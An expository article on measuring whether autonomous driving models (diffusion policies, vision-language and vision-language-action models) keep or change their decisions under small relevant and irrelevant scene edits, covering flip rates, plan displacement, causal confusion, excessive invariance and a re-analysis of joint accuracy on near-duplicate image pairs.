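# Consistency of autonomous driving decisions under small changes in the visual scene

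## Driving models, their decisions and pairs of scenes

Learned driving systems use a neural network to turn camera images into a decision about where the car should go next. Researchers who study the consistency of these systems want to know whether that decision stays the same when an unimportant detail of the scene changes, and whether it changes when an important detail does. They usually test this with scene pairs, giving the same model two nearly identical scenes and comparing the results.

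A careful driver slows down when a pedestrian at the kerb is about to step out in front of the car. If the pedestrian were absent and everything else were the same, the driver would carry on. Removing the pedestrian is therefore a relevant change, meaning one that changes the correct decision. A change from daylight to dusk is irrelevant as long as the pedestrian remains visible, because the driver should still slow down.

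Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, made sets of this kind from real recordings. Each set contained the original frame, a copy without the pedestrian and a copy with a night-style filter, and they compared the plans of six models across these versions. Both copies are counterfactual edits, which change one chosen thing in a recorded image and keep the rest. When a person is removed, software fills the hole with plausible background (inpainting).

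The example oversimplifies the distinction between relevant and irrelevant changes. Real darkness reduces how far a driver can see and may justify a lower speed, so "irrelevant" fits a filter that leaves everything visible better than it fits true night. A pedestrian matters only if the car would come near her. To test this, Yang and colleagues take the plan a model makes for the street without the pedestrian and check whether it would pass within 1 m of where she actually went. If it would, the model should react to her. If not, removing her should not change the plan. The same pedestrian can therefore be relevant for a model that plans to drive far and irrelevant for one that plans to creep forward.

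### Three kinds of model

A driving policy maps camera images and the vehicle's state, such as its speed, to a planned path or directly to controls. Developers usually train policies to imitate recorded human driving, which risks causal confusion (the model learns a correlate of the driver's action instead of its cause). *DiffusionDrive* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a current policy that starts from 20 typical paths, found by clustering the training data, and adds a little random noise to them. The network then refines the noisy paths in two steps, guided by the scene, and scores each one. The highest-scoring path becomes the plan.

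A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Some VLMs are general-purpose systems, such as GPT-4o, and others have had extra training on driving questions. None controls a vehicle in these tests. Xie, Kong and colleagues asked 12 VLMs multiple-choice and open questions in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, such as whether the car at a given point in the image is going ahead, turning left or turning right.

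A vision-language-action model (VLA) usually writes text about the scene and also outputs a path. Designs differ in how the text reaches the path:

- Renz, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SimLingo*, have the model write a short commentary on what to do and why. One further pass through the network, which takes the commentary as input, then yields the path.
- Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *AutoVLA*, add 2,048 short vehicle movements to the language model's vocabulary, so that the plan continues the same sequence as the text. The model can skip the reasoning in simple scenes.
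- NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) pairs a language model, which links what is in the scene to a driving decision, with a separate diffusion decoder that produces the path.

The table lists the models' inputs and outputs. The entries for the two Alpamayo models follow NVIDIA's model cards, *Alpamayo R1 10B* and *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026).

| Model | Kind | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | Driving policy | Front camera images and LiDAR (laser range) data | Scored candidate paths over 4 s |
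| SimLingo | VLA | One camera image, speed, and the next two route points or a command such as "turn left" | Commentary; points 0.25 s apart for speed and 1 m apart for steering |
| AutoVLA | VLA | Three cameras with four frames each, a driving instruction, speed, acceleration and past actions | Optional reasoning text, then a path |
| Alpamayo-R1 | VLA | Four cameras with four frames each, past motion, user commands | A stated reason and a 6.4 s path of 64 points |
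| Alpamayo 1.5 | VLA | The same by default, plus navigation guidance; the number of cameras can vary | The same, plus answers to questions |

The version of a model matters when comparing results. Yang and colleagues ran DiffusionDrive with only the front camera and vehicle state, without LiDAR. NVIDIA now presents Alpamayo-R1 under the name *Alpamayo 1*. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, treat Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 as identical except for the last stage of training, but the model card for 1.5 lists a newer language model, Cosmos-Reason2, and new kinds of input. A difference between their test results could therefore come from the last stage of training, the language model or the inputs. NVIDIA also offers a larger successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters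 and up to seven cameras, which neither study tested.

### What counts as the same decision

When a model picks from a list or answers yes or no, a decision flip is a change in its answer between the two scenes of a pair, and the flip rate is the share of pairs with a flip. A good model has a flip rate near zero for irrelevant changes and flips to the right answer for nearly all relevant ones.

Free-text decisions need labels before flips can be counted. Manalu and colleagues had a second language model classify each stated decision by speed (stop, slow down, keep speed, accelerate) and by direction (left, straight, right). This is convenient, but a classification error looks just like a flip, and two very different degrees of braking can get the same label.

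Two paths almost never coincide exactly, so for paths researchers measure a distance. Plan displacement is the average distance between the paths planned for the two scenes. If $X_i$ and $Y_i$ are the positions of the car at the same moment $i$ in the two plans, and there are $n$ such moments, then

$$D(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert X_i-Y_i\rVert .$$

Suppose a model plans three points, one second apart, on a straight road. The points lie 4, 7 and 9 m ahead with the pedestrian in view, and 5, 10 and 15 m ahead without her. The gaps are 1, 3 and 6 m, so the plan displacement, which is their mean, is about 3.3 m.

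The displacement measures how far the plan moved, but not in which direction. If the model had responded to the pedestrian by speeding up, with points at 6, 13 and 21 m, the gaps and the displacement would have been the same. The researcher therefore has to check separately whether the plan moved the right way.

The average also depends on how far ahead the plan reaches. In the example, it is only 2 m over the first two points, since plans tend to diverge with time. Yang and colleagues compare all six models over 2.5 seconds, the longest period their plans all cover, in steps of 0.1 seconds. They chose 0.5 m as the threshold for deciding whether a plan has moved, though this is not a natural boundary.

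Manalu and colleagues report the same average under its usual name, average displacement error (ADE), along with the distance between the two endpoints, final displacement error (FDE). Both are called errors because most driving papers use them to compare a model's plan with the path a human driver took, where a large value means a bad plan. When they are used to compare two plans from the same model, a large value only means that the plan changed a lot.

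### Open loop, closed loop and the recordings

In an open-loop test, the model receives recorded data, and its plan doesn't affect what the cameras show next. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), such tests are reproducible and need few resources, but they cannot measure errors that build up over time or the ability to recover from them. In a closed-loop test, the model's actions move the car, nearly always a simulated one, and each new image depends on the car's position. Much of this work uses CARLA, a simulator with game-engine graphics. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) names Bench2Drive, a set of 220 CARLA routes with one difficult situation each, as the default benchmark. Some newer simulators rebuild real streets from camera images. One is HUGSIM, which *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026)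 uses to test policies in traffic that reacts to the car.

Open-loop and closed-loop results often disagree. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives several reasons. Open-loop scores cover situations that a human driver reached, while closed-loop scores cover situations that result from the model's own driving. Open-loop measures also tend to penalise sensible plans that differ from the human's, and the other road users in a recording cannot respond to the model's actions. Closed-loop results depend on details of the simulator and of the controller that follows the planned path.

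The objection that open-loop tests penalize sensible alternatives is much weaker for scene pairs, because the model's two plans are compared with each other. The other objections still apply. A displacement of 3 m in a single plan may disappear when the model plans again a moment later, or it may grow into a collision, and an open-loop test cannot show which. Closed-loop tests have a drawback too, because the cameras record different views once the two runs diverge, and only the opening moments still form a clean pair.

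Research on this topic often uses the same few collections of recordings. nuScenes holds 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Several sets of driving questions build on it, including DriveLM, which Xie and colleagues started from. BDD100K consists of 100,000 short videos from American roads, labeled by weather and time of day. KITTI is older and smaller, and contains daytime recordings from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany.

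NAVSIM, the fourth, sits between open and closed loop. *NAVSIM* (2024) introduced it as a "non-reactive" simulation on real recordings. In the procedure *BLUE* (2026) describes, the model makes one plan for the next 4 seconds, a simulated controller follows it, and all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score rewards progress, comfort and avoiding collisions. A second version adds views rendered in advance from positions near the human driver's path, but, as *LaWanle* (2026) points out, the model still never receives a view that its own plan produced. By the definition above, NAVSIM is open loop. Manalu and colleagues also use NVIDIA's Physical AI recordings, which NVIDIA says total 1,727 hours from 25 countries.

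### Variation from one run to the next

Many of these models give different outputs when run twice on the same scene. A language model draws each word from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it departs from the most likely word. Xie and colleagues set it to 0.2, which is low but leaves some randomness in the answers. A diffusion model's randomness comes from its starting noise. Liao and colleagues want this variation, since different noise should lead to different plausible paths. TransFuser, the older policy they began from, doesn't vary in this way because it computes a single path without sampling.

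Random variation between runs can be large enough to mislead. If a model answers "slow down" nine times out of ten for an image and "keep speed" the tenth time, two independent runs on that image will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. If the model varied this much on every image, a study that ran each scene once would find flips in about 18% of its pairs even if the changes to the scenes had no effect.

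One remedy is to start both scenes of a pair from the same random noise. Yang and colleagues do this by fixing DiffusionDrive's seed, the number that determines the noise. Manalu and colleagues use three seeds and compare only runs with the same seed. Sharing a seed probably works better for diffusion than for text, because one different word early in a text changes the probabilities of everything after it, and the shared seed then does little to keep the two runs similar. The more direct remedy is to run the unchanged scene several times, measure how much the results vary, and attribute to the edit only the change that exceeds this variation.

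### Consistency and its neighbours

Accuracy does not show whether a model changes its decision when the scene requires it. Xie and colleagues found that "going ahead" was the correct answer to about 78.6% of DriveLM's multiple-choice questions about the car's own next movement, so they resampled the questions. On the original set, a model that always answers "going ahead" would be right more than three-quarters of the time and would never change its answer, even if someone stepped into the road.

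Two models with equal accuracy can also behave very differently under an irrelevant change. Suppose each gets 80% of the original images right and 80% of the edited ones. The first model fails on the same fifth of the scenes both times, with the same wrong answers, so its decisions never flip. The second fails on an entirely different fifth each time, so its decisions flip in 40% of the pairs.

Stability over successive frames concerns a single drive. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) explains that engineers care about it because a controller turns each planned path into steering and speed commands, so a path that jumps between frames can unsettle the car. A model may plan smoothly from frame to frame and still plan differently at dusk than at noon.

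For VLAs, consistency can also mean agreement between a model's text and its own plan. Renz and colleagues give the example of a model whose text mentions a red light while its actions accelerate the car. NVIDIA made this agreement one of its goals in training Alpamayo-R1, and Manalu and colleagues check it by testing whether a path ends on the side named in the text. The check needs only one scene, so it can miss a model's failure to respond to a change between scenes. For example, a model that wrote "slowing for the pedestrian" and slowed down both on the street with her and on the street without her would pass both times.

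## What a changed or unchanged decision can prove

In ordinary recordings, many features of a scene vary together. Pedestrians are more common near crossings, where drivers are going slowly. If a model plans shorter paths whenever pedestrians are around, it may be responding to the painted stripes or the car's low speed instead. A scene pair separates these possibilities by changing one feature and keeping the others the same.

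The decision $A$ of a model can be written as

$$A=f(C,N,E).$$

Here $C$ stands for the causes, meaning the features that should determine the decision, such as a pedestrian ahead, a red light or the car's speed. $N$ stands for irrelevant features, such as the colour of a parked car, and $E$ for noise, such as the random numbers a diffusion model starts from. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) similarly describes the action of the expert, the person or program that a model imitates, as a function of its true causes and noise. The trained model's function may depend on features the expert ignored and leave out features the expert used.

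An edit is an intervention on this function, because it sets one feature to a chosen value. If removing a pedestrian changes $c$ to $c'$, the effect in that scene is the difference between $f(c,n,e)$ and $f(c',n,e)$, with the same noise both times. When the two decisions differ, the model's output must depend on something the edit altered. This conclusion applies only to that scene, and the edit may have altered more than the researcher intended. The pair also does not show what a human would have done in the edited scene, so the researcher still has to work out which decision is correct.

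### Four results and their rival explanations

| Change | Decision | Usual reading | Rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Changed | The model uses the feature | It reacts to a trace of the edit |
| Relevant | Unchanged | The model misses the feature | The scene contains another reason for the same decision |
| Irrelevant | Unchanged | The model is robust | It is blind to the scene |
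| Irrelevant | Changed | The model is unstable | The outputs vary from run to run, or the change mattered after all |

A model that ignores its cameras will be perfectly steady under a change of light. For pedestrians who require no reaction, Yang and colleagues compute a score of $\exp(-D/0.5\text{ m})$, where $D$ is how far the plan moves when the pedestrian is removed from the scene. An unchanged plan scores 1, and a plan that moves by half a metre scores 0.37. They note that a policy blind to pedestrians would also score 1, so they read this score alongside a second one, for pedestrians who do require a reaction, on which that policy scores 0.

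A driving system's decision can stay the same after a relevant change, such as the removal of a pedestrian from the image, even if the system is working properly. If the light is red, the car should stop with or without the pedestrian. Other cars in the recording may still be waiting for her after the edit, so the car has reason to wait behind them. The recorded speed can also reflect her presence, because the human driver may have started to brake before the frame in question. Sometimes the edit fails: an independent detector still found the pedestrian in 8.5% of the images from which Yang and colleagues had removed her.

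When the decision changes after a pedestrian is removed from the image, the model may have responded to the pedestrian's absence or to the smudge left by the inpainting. Comparing the decisions on these two images alone cannot show which one caused the change.

If a scene allows two acceptable decisions, such as waiting behind a parked van or pulling out around it, switching between them after an irrelevant visual change may be harmless. A policy that scores several candidate paths can switch between two with nearly equal scores after a tiny change in the image. The switch is inconsistent, but calling it dangerous would require evidence that one of the paths was bad.

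### What a sound test needs

Let $r$ be the share of pairs with a relevant change in which a model flips its decision, and $q$ the share for pairs with an irrelevant change. A blind model has $r=q=0$, a model that flips after every edit has $r=q=1$, and one that flips at random in 30% of pairs has $r=q=0.3$. A test with only irrelevant changes would rank the blind model first, while a test with only relevant changes would give the top rank to the model that always flips. A test with both kinds of change shows that all three models fail, because none of them has $r$ above $q$. Studies of recorded pairs apply the same principle when they give credit only if the model gets both scenes right.

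The two kinds of edit should also change the image by similar amounts. A night filter changes every pixel, whereas removing a distant pedestrian changes very few. A model that responded only to the amount of visual change would look unstable in this comparison. If the relevant edits were the larger ones, the same model would appear to respond correctly to relevant details.

The test must also record the direction of each response. Yang and colleagues examined 121 cases in which the pedestrian's presence shifted the car's plan. The shift left more distance between the car and the pedestrian in 43 cases and less in 42.

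To account for traces left by the edit, the researcher needs a control edit that leaves the same kind of trace but removes nothing important. Yang and colleagues pasted inpainted patches onto empty road and estimated that such traces account for 5–17% of the effect of removing a pedestrian. This may understate the effect of the traces, because a patch on empty road may lie in a less important part of the image than the place where the pedestrian stood. Even if the average is small, the patch may account for most of the effect in some image pairs. A better control would put the patch at the same distance as the pedestrian and just as close to the planned path.

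### When a tiny change should alter the decision

Many driving decisions have a threshold, so two nearly identical scenes can have different correct answers. A car that travels at speed $v$ and brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 10 m/s and 4 m/s², this is 12.5 m. Suppose that an obstacle blocks the lane, the car can't brake any harder, and the next lane is free. If the obstacle is 12.6 m away, the car can brake in its own lane and stop 10 cm short. If it is 12.4 m away, the car would still be moving at about 0.9 m/s when it hit the obstacle, so it should steer around it as well. The obstacle has moved by only 20 cm, but the correct decision is different.

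The threshold depends on the assumptions. At 10 m/s, a delay of 0.1 s before the brakes act adds a metre to the stopping distance. Raising the speed to 10.1 m/s increases the braking distance from 12.5 m to 12.75 m. Yang and colleagues subtract 2 m from the distance to the pedestrian when they calculate the braking a scene demands, so braking at 4 m/s² is enough only if the pedestrian is at least 14.5 m away. Anyone who uses pairs this close together has to know the car's speed, brakes and safety margin before calling a flip right or wrong.

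Some training data contains abrupt changes in driving decisions by design. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2019) used an automated driver to collect demonstrations in CARLA. The driver could read the exact positions of all road users from the simulator. It slowed down in proportion to the distance when a pedestrian was between 5 and 15 m away, and braked to a full stop below 5 m. A policy that copied this driver perfectly would make different decisions at 5.1 m and 4.9 m.

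A series of scenes can show whether a threshold is well placed, which a single pair cannot. The researcher might move the obstacle from 16 m to 9 m in small steps and record the decision each time. A well-placed threshold produces a single switch, in the right direction and close to the calculated distance. Because the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed, the switch should come near 3.1 m at 5 m/s and near 50 m at 20 m/s. Changing the obstacle's colour should not move the switching point. With an unstable threshold, the decision may switch back and forth along the series, or the switching point may depend on the colour or the random seed.

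Thresholds also make flip rates hard to compare. Suppose a dusk filter shifts the distance at which a model switches decisions from 12.5 m to 12.8 m. Only obstacles between these distances then cause a flip. If the obstacles in the test are spread evenly from 0 to 30 m, 1% of the pairs will flip. If the researcher picks difficult scenes with obstacles spread evenly between 12 and 13 m, 30% will flip, although the model and its defect are the same. A flip at 25 m, far from the threshold, would indicate a much larger error.

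### Causal confusion

A model can imitate recorded driving almost perfectly and still depend on the wrong features. De Haan and colleagues give the example of a dashboard lamp that comes on when the driver brakes. Because braking lasts for a while, a lit lamp at one moment predicts braking at the next, so a model trained on images that include the dashboard can learn to brake only when the lamp is on. An identical model trained with the dashboard hidden has to learn from the road, and it brakes for pedestrians. Both models have low errors on the recordings, but the first fails when it controls the car, because the lamp stays dark until something else makes the car brake.

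De Haan and colleagues mostly call causal confusion "causal misidentification". *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025), a later theoretical paper, describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause that makes the driver brake and so lights the lamp.

The dashboard is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues tested the mechanism in five simulated control tasks, including the video game Pong and MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They trained pairs of identical networks on the same expert demonstrations. One network in each pair also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the screen. All the networks reached near-zero error on demonstrations held back from training. When they had to act for themselves, those given the previous action needed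 many more demonstrations to do as well as the others, or never did. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted the expert's actions better but played worse.

Measurements from MountainCar show why the fault is hard to find in recordings. The two true causes of the expert's action shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with it, while the irrelevant feature shared 0.65 bits, making it a better predictor than one of the causes. After the researchers accounted for the previous state and action, all three values fell below 0.03 bits, so anyone relying on a standard statistical test would have concluded that none of the features was a cause.

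The driving evidence in the 2019 paper is less direct. It comes from an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, which compared policies with and without access to the car's past path. The policy with access predicted recorded driving better, with a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989 (lower is better), but it had more collisions (6.49 against 3.38) and needed more interventions (2.94 against 1.30). The reported ranges around these figures overlap, and nobody altered the past path to check whether the policy was copying its own past actions. The result fits causal confusion, but the control tasks are better evidence because the researchers added the misleading feature themselves.

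The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to find the true causes by intervention:

1. They train one network under random masks, each of which hides some of the input features. With $n$ features there are $2^n$ masks, and each mask is a hypothesis about which features the expert used.
2. They let the network act under different masks and record the total reward of each run.
3. A linear regression estimates how much each feature contributes to the reward, which avoids trying every mask. With 30 features there would be about a billion.

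In MountainCar and in Hopper, which simulates a one-legged robot, this method identified the correct features and recovered most of the lost performance after tens of runs. A competing imitation method needed about 1,500 runs in Hopper. Asking the expert what to do in situations where the masked versions disagreed also helped in these two tasks, but not in the video games.

The method works best when each input number describes a separate feature, which is not true of the pixels in a camera image. For the games, the researchers therefore used another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. They did not test the method in realistic driving, where trying out masks would mean letting some very bad policies control the car. Later proposals, including *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) and *GABRIL* (2025), which uses human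 gaze, add constraints to the training instead.

### Policies that stay stopped

Codevilla and colleagues found a similar fault in closed-loop driving. A car waiting at a red light will almost always still be waiting a moment later, so low speed predicts no acceleration. Their policies learned this link and often failed to set off again. The researchers called this the inertia problem and counted an episode as a case if the car had stood still with no throttle for at least 8 seconds before time ran out. When the light turns green, the scene changes in a relevant way but the decision stays the same. The policy may well detect the green light and still give more weight to the car's speed.

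When Codevilla and colleagues trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of demonstrations, the share of episodes that failed because of the inertia problem rose with the amount of data. They then trained the network to also predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would depend less on the speed it received as an input. Some policies still got stuck, but the success rate in a new town with new weather rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads, from 54% to 56% in regular traffic and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic.

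A finding about one trained network may not apply to another with the same design. In the same experiments, two networks differed only in the random seed used for training, yet one tended to run into other vehicles and the other often stopped when there was no threat. Testing a single released model can establish how that model behaves, but supporting a claim about the design requires several training runs.

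### Planning from the car's own motion

A model could score well on nuScenes, then the most common open-loop driving test, without using cameras. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network that received only the car's speed, acceleration, yaw angle and a driving command. Its plans were on average 0.35 m from the human driver's path. VAD, a full driving policy with cameras, averaged 0.37 m when it also received the motion data. One reason is that the car drives straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data, where continuing as before is usually right.

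The researchers then intervened on VAD's inputs one at a time:

| Input to VAD | Average distance from the human path | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.37 m | 0.33% |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m | 0.54% |
| Speed input halved | 3.19 m | 1.71% |
| Speed input set to zero | 6.16 m | 7.98% |

The reaction to speed is partly correct, since a car going half as fast should plan a shorter path. The small effect of blank images is worrying, because blanking removed every pedestrian, vehicle and lane marking at once. A policy that plans almost the same path without any images can't be relying on them much in most scenes. The cameras did contribute something, since without them the collision rate rose and the rate at which plans crossed the edge of the road increased from 2.47% to 3.71%.

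These figures describe policies from 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current ones, but the error measure is still weak. For the six newer policies Yang and colleagues tested, removing the pedestrian changed the nuScenes error by at most 0.07 m, so the measure can't show whether a policy's decision depended on the pedestrian.

### Excessive invariance

In their work on image classifiers, *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) call a network excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the correct answer changes. They define the correct answer as the judgement of an "oracle", such as a human. They call a change that alters this judgement "semantic" and any other change "nuisance". These categories correspond to relevant and irrelevant changes in driving.

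To show the failure, the researchers built a classifier that can run backwards, turning its internal numbers back into an image. Only some of these numbers determine the predicted class. The researchers took those from one image and the rest from another, then ran the classifier backwards. The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A different method produced similar failures in a standard network. Making such pictures requires access to the inside of the model, so they show what it can overlook but not how often this happens in practice.

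Jacobsen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards correct labels but does not require the network to use every feature relevant to them. Imitation learning has the same limitation. If the car's speed already predicts the human driver's path to within a few tens of centimetres, learning to use information about the pedestrian as well reduces a policy's training error very little.

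Training a model to keep its answer under small changes can also teach it to ignore changes that matter. The standard method limits how much an image's pixel values may change and trains the model to give the same answer for every change within that limit. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, point out that some changes within the limit may alter the correct answer, in which case the model learns to give the wrong one.

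In a greyscale street image of 1,600 by 900 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, the size of a change can be measured as the square root of the summed squared pixel differences. Darkening every pixel by 0.1 is then a change of 120. Erasing a distant pedestrian who covers 1,000 pixels is a change of about 16 if each of those pixels changes by 0.5. A policy trained to keep its plan under every change up to 120 must therefore also keep it when the pedestrian appears or disappears.

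Tramèr and colleagues altered 100 handwritten digits by up to 0.4 per pixel and asked people to label the results. A mathematical proof guaranteed that one classifier would stay correct on at least 87% of the original test digits under any change of this size. The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the altered digits but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. Agreement fell to 12% on 50 digits that one of the researchers had altered by hand. The proof was valid, but it assumed that changes of this size never alter the correct label. In a further experiment, networks trained to withstand larger changes were more likely to keep the original label when the correct one had changed.

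Images of digits are far simpler than street scenes, so these percentages don't show how often driving models fail. The argument depends only on the mismatch between pixel distance and meaning, so it also applies to driving. Tramèr and colleagues also prove that finding a distance measure without this mismatch is as hard as solving the original task. For driving, a perfect rule for which changes are irrelevant would amount to knowing the right decision in every scene.

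The conflict is smaller when researchers decide which changes are irrelevant by whether they alter the image's meaning. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts that leave a digit's identity intact to the training, the networks agreed with people more often. Networks trained to withstand large pixel changes still agreed with people less often than an ordinary network did.

Normal testing can miss excessive invariance if the data lacks the images that would expose it. The digit collection contains clean, centred digits and hardly any that lie halfway between a 3 and a 5. Driving recordings have a similar gap, because they rarely show the same street at nearly the same moment with and without the feature that should change the decision.

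## Pairs of similar scenes found in recorded driving

Although exact pairs are rare in driving recordings, many recorded moments look nearly alike. Researchers can search for these and use them as scene pairs without editing anything. They run every image through a neural network that turns it into a list of numbers, its embedding. A program then compares the embeddings and keeps the pairs whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and people label the right action for each image. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

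$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which equals 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the main driving test of this kind, *AutoDriDM*, which they later renamed Drive-P2D. It has about 6,650 questions on front-camera images from nuScenes, KITTI and BDD100K. To keep the questions varied, they removed near-duplicates, defined as pairs whose embeddings from ResNet-50, an image-classification network, had a cosine similarity above 0.9. They then used the same filter to assemble 60 near-duplicate pairs for a separate robustness test. Some automatic filter is needed because the benchmark's 1,295 images alone form about 838,000 possible pairs.

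For each image in a pair, the models had to choose the best action from six options: drive straight, slow down or make an emergency stop, turn left, turn right, change lanes, or stay still. They wrote out their reasoning before choosing. Two experienced drivers labelled each image independently, and a third person settled disagreements. Tang and colleagues ran each configuration twice and averaged the results.

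### The results

The table gives the share of single images each model got right and the share of pairs in which it got both images right. The other two columns are calculated from these figures.

| Model | Single images right | Square of that share | Both images right | Pairs with exactly one right, out of 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4B | 37.50% | 14.1% | 5.36% | 36 |
| Gemma 27B | 42.86% | 18.4% | 10.71% | 36 |
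| Llama 11B | 32.14% | 10.3% | 1.79% | 34 |
| Llama 90B | 32.14% | 10.3% | 12.50% | 22 |
| LLaVA 7B | 44.64% | 19.9% | 0.00% | 50 |
| LLaVA 72B | 48.21% | 23.2% | 21.43% | 30 |
| Phi 6B | 43.75% | 19.1% | 1.79% | 47 |
| Qwen 7B | 39.29% | 15.4% | 5.36% | 38 |
| Qwen 72B | 44.64% | 19.9% | 10.71% | 38 |

The percentages fit 56 pairs, not 60. One pair out of 56 is 1.79%, while one out of 60 is 1.67%, and averaging two runs over 60 pairs cannot produce 1.79% either. (Two runs over 28 pairs would give the same fractions, but that is even further from the stated number.)

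All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and the table leaves out GPT-4.1, which had the best overall score on the main benchmark. Eight of the nine did worse on the paired images than on the same question across the whole benchmark. Qwen 72B, for example, scored 54.7% on the whole benchmark and 44.6% on the pairs. Only LLaVA 7B did better on the pairs, scoring 44.6% compared with 41.4% on the whole benchmark.

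### How far joint accuracy can vary

Let $p$ be the share of single images a model gets right, $J$ the share of pairs with both right, and $S$ the share with exactly one right. A pair with one right answer contributes half as many correct images as a pair with two, so

$$p=J+\tfrac{1}{2}S .$$

$S$ cannot be negative, so $J$ is at most $p$. The shares $J$ and $S$ cannot add up to more than 1 either, and putting $S=2(p-J)$ into that condition gives $J\ge 2p-1$. Together,

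$$\max(0,\,2p-1)\;\le\; J\;\le\; p .$$

A model with a single-image accuracy of 44.64% can therefore have a joint accuracy anywhere between 0% and 44.64%. LLaVA 7B and Qwen 72B both have this single-image accuracy, but LLaVA 7B has a joint accuracy of 0% and Qwen 72B has 10.71%.

Tang and colleagues compare the joint accuracy with $p^2$, the value expected if success on one image were independent of success on the other. They argue that a model relying on relevant features should score close to $p^2$, and that a much lower score suggests that irrelevant features shared by the two images influenced the decision. By their test, joint accuracy is significantly below $p^2$ at the 5% level for Llama 11B, LLaVA 7B and Phi, and at the 10% level for Gemma 4B and Qwen 7B.

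The square is the wrong target for a model that understands the scenes. Some pairs are harder than others, and the two images of a pair tend to be similarly hard. Suppose a model has probability $\theta$ of being right on either image of a pair, with $\theta$ varying from pair to pair. Even if chance alone decides each answer once $\theta$ is fixed, the joint accuracy is the average of $\theta^2$, which is

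$$J=p^2+\operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The variance is never negative, so uneven difficulty raises the joint accuracy above the square of the single-image accuracy. If half the pairs are easy ($\theta=0.8$) and half are hard ($\theta=0.1$), the single-image accuracy is 45% and its square is about 20%, but the model gets both images right in 32.5% of pairs.

Stable understanding would raise joint accuracy further. A model that understood 45% of the pairs and failed on the rest would get both images right in 45% of all pairs. This holds whether or not the two images call for the same action, since a model that understands a pair gives the right answer for each image. A joint accuracy near the square of the single-image accuracy, such as LLaVA 72B's 21.4% against a square of 23.2%, is therefore weak evidence of understanding. A model that guessed evenly among the six options would also match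 its square, getting 16.7% of images and 2.8% of pairs right.

### Repeated answers

LLaVA 7B got exactly one image right in 50 of the 56 pairs and both wrong in the other six. If its answers to the two images in a pair had been independent, it would have gotten exactly one right in about 28 pairs at the same accuracy. Success on one image was therefore linked to failure on the other.

A model that gives the same answer to both images in a pair can be right on at most one of them if their right answers differ. On a test made up only of such pairs, its joint accuracy is 0%, however high its single-image accuracy. On pairs with identical right answers, the same model would reach the highest possible joint accuracy, which equals its single-image accuracy $p$. The mix of pairs alone can therefore move such a model's joint accuracy from the lowest possible value to the highest.

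Simply preferring one answer also lowers the joint accuracy. Suppose a model ignores the image and answers "slow down" 80% of the time and "drive straight" 15% of the time. On pairs where each of these answers is correct for one image, it would get 47.5% of single images right. It would get both images right in only 12% of pairs, compared with 22.6% for the square of its single-image accuracy.

Instability could also produce this low score, if both images in a pair had the same right answer and the model kept switching. This is less likely for LLaVA 7B, because it answers each image without seeing the other, so an unstable model would sometimes get both right by luck. If the images in all 56 pairs were equally difficult and each pair had the same right answer, LLaVA 7B should have got both right in about 11 pairs or more. It did so in none. Giving the same answer to both images would explain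 this result without relying on chance. If LLaVA 7B did that in every pair, the two images must have had different right answers in at least 50 of the 56 pairs.

The main benchmark offers some indirect support for this reading. Tang and colleagues report results for high-risk scenes, where the driver will usually need to brake or yield. On the best-action question, LLaVA 7B's accuracy drops from 41.4% over all scenes to 21.4% in high-risk ones, and Phi's drops from 44.6% to 26.4%. These are the two models that most often got exactly one image of a pair right. A tendency to answer "drive straight" would explain both results, although poor recognition of hazards could also cause the drop. Such one-sided answering occurs elsewhere. In *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?*, Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar (2026) tested a model that was right on 85.8% of questions with the answer "no" and only 43.8%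 of those with the answer "yes".

The large shortfalls are therefore good evidence that some of the smaller models failed to distinguish similar scenes that needed different actions, but they don't show why. A model influenced by the background that two images share would repeat its answer within a pair but vary it between pairs. A model biased toward one answer would give it for almost every image, and its score would look the same.

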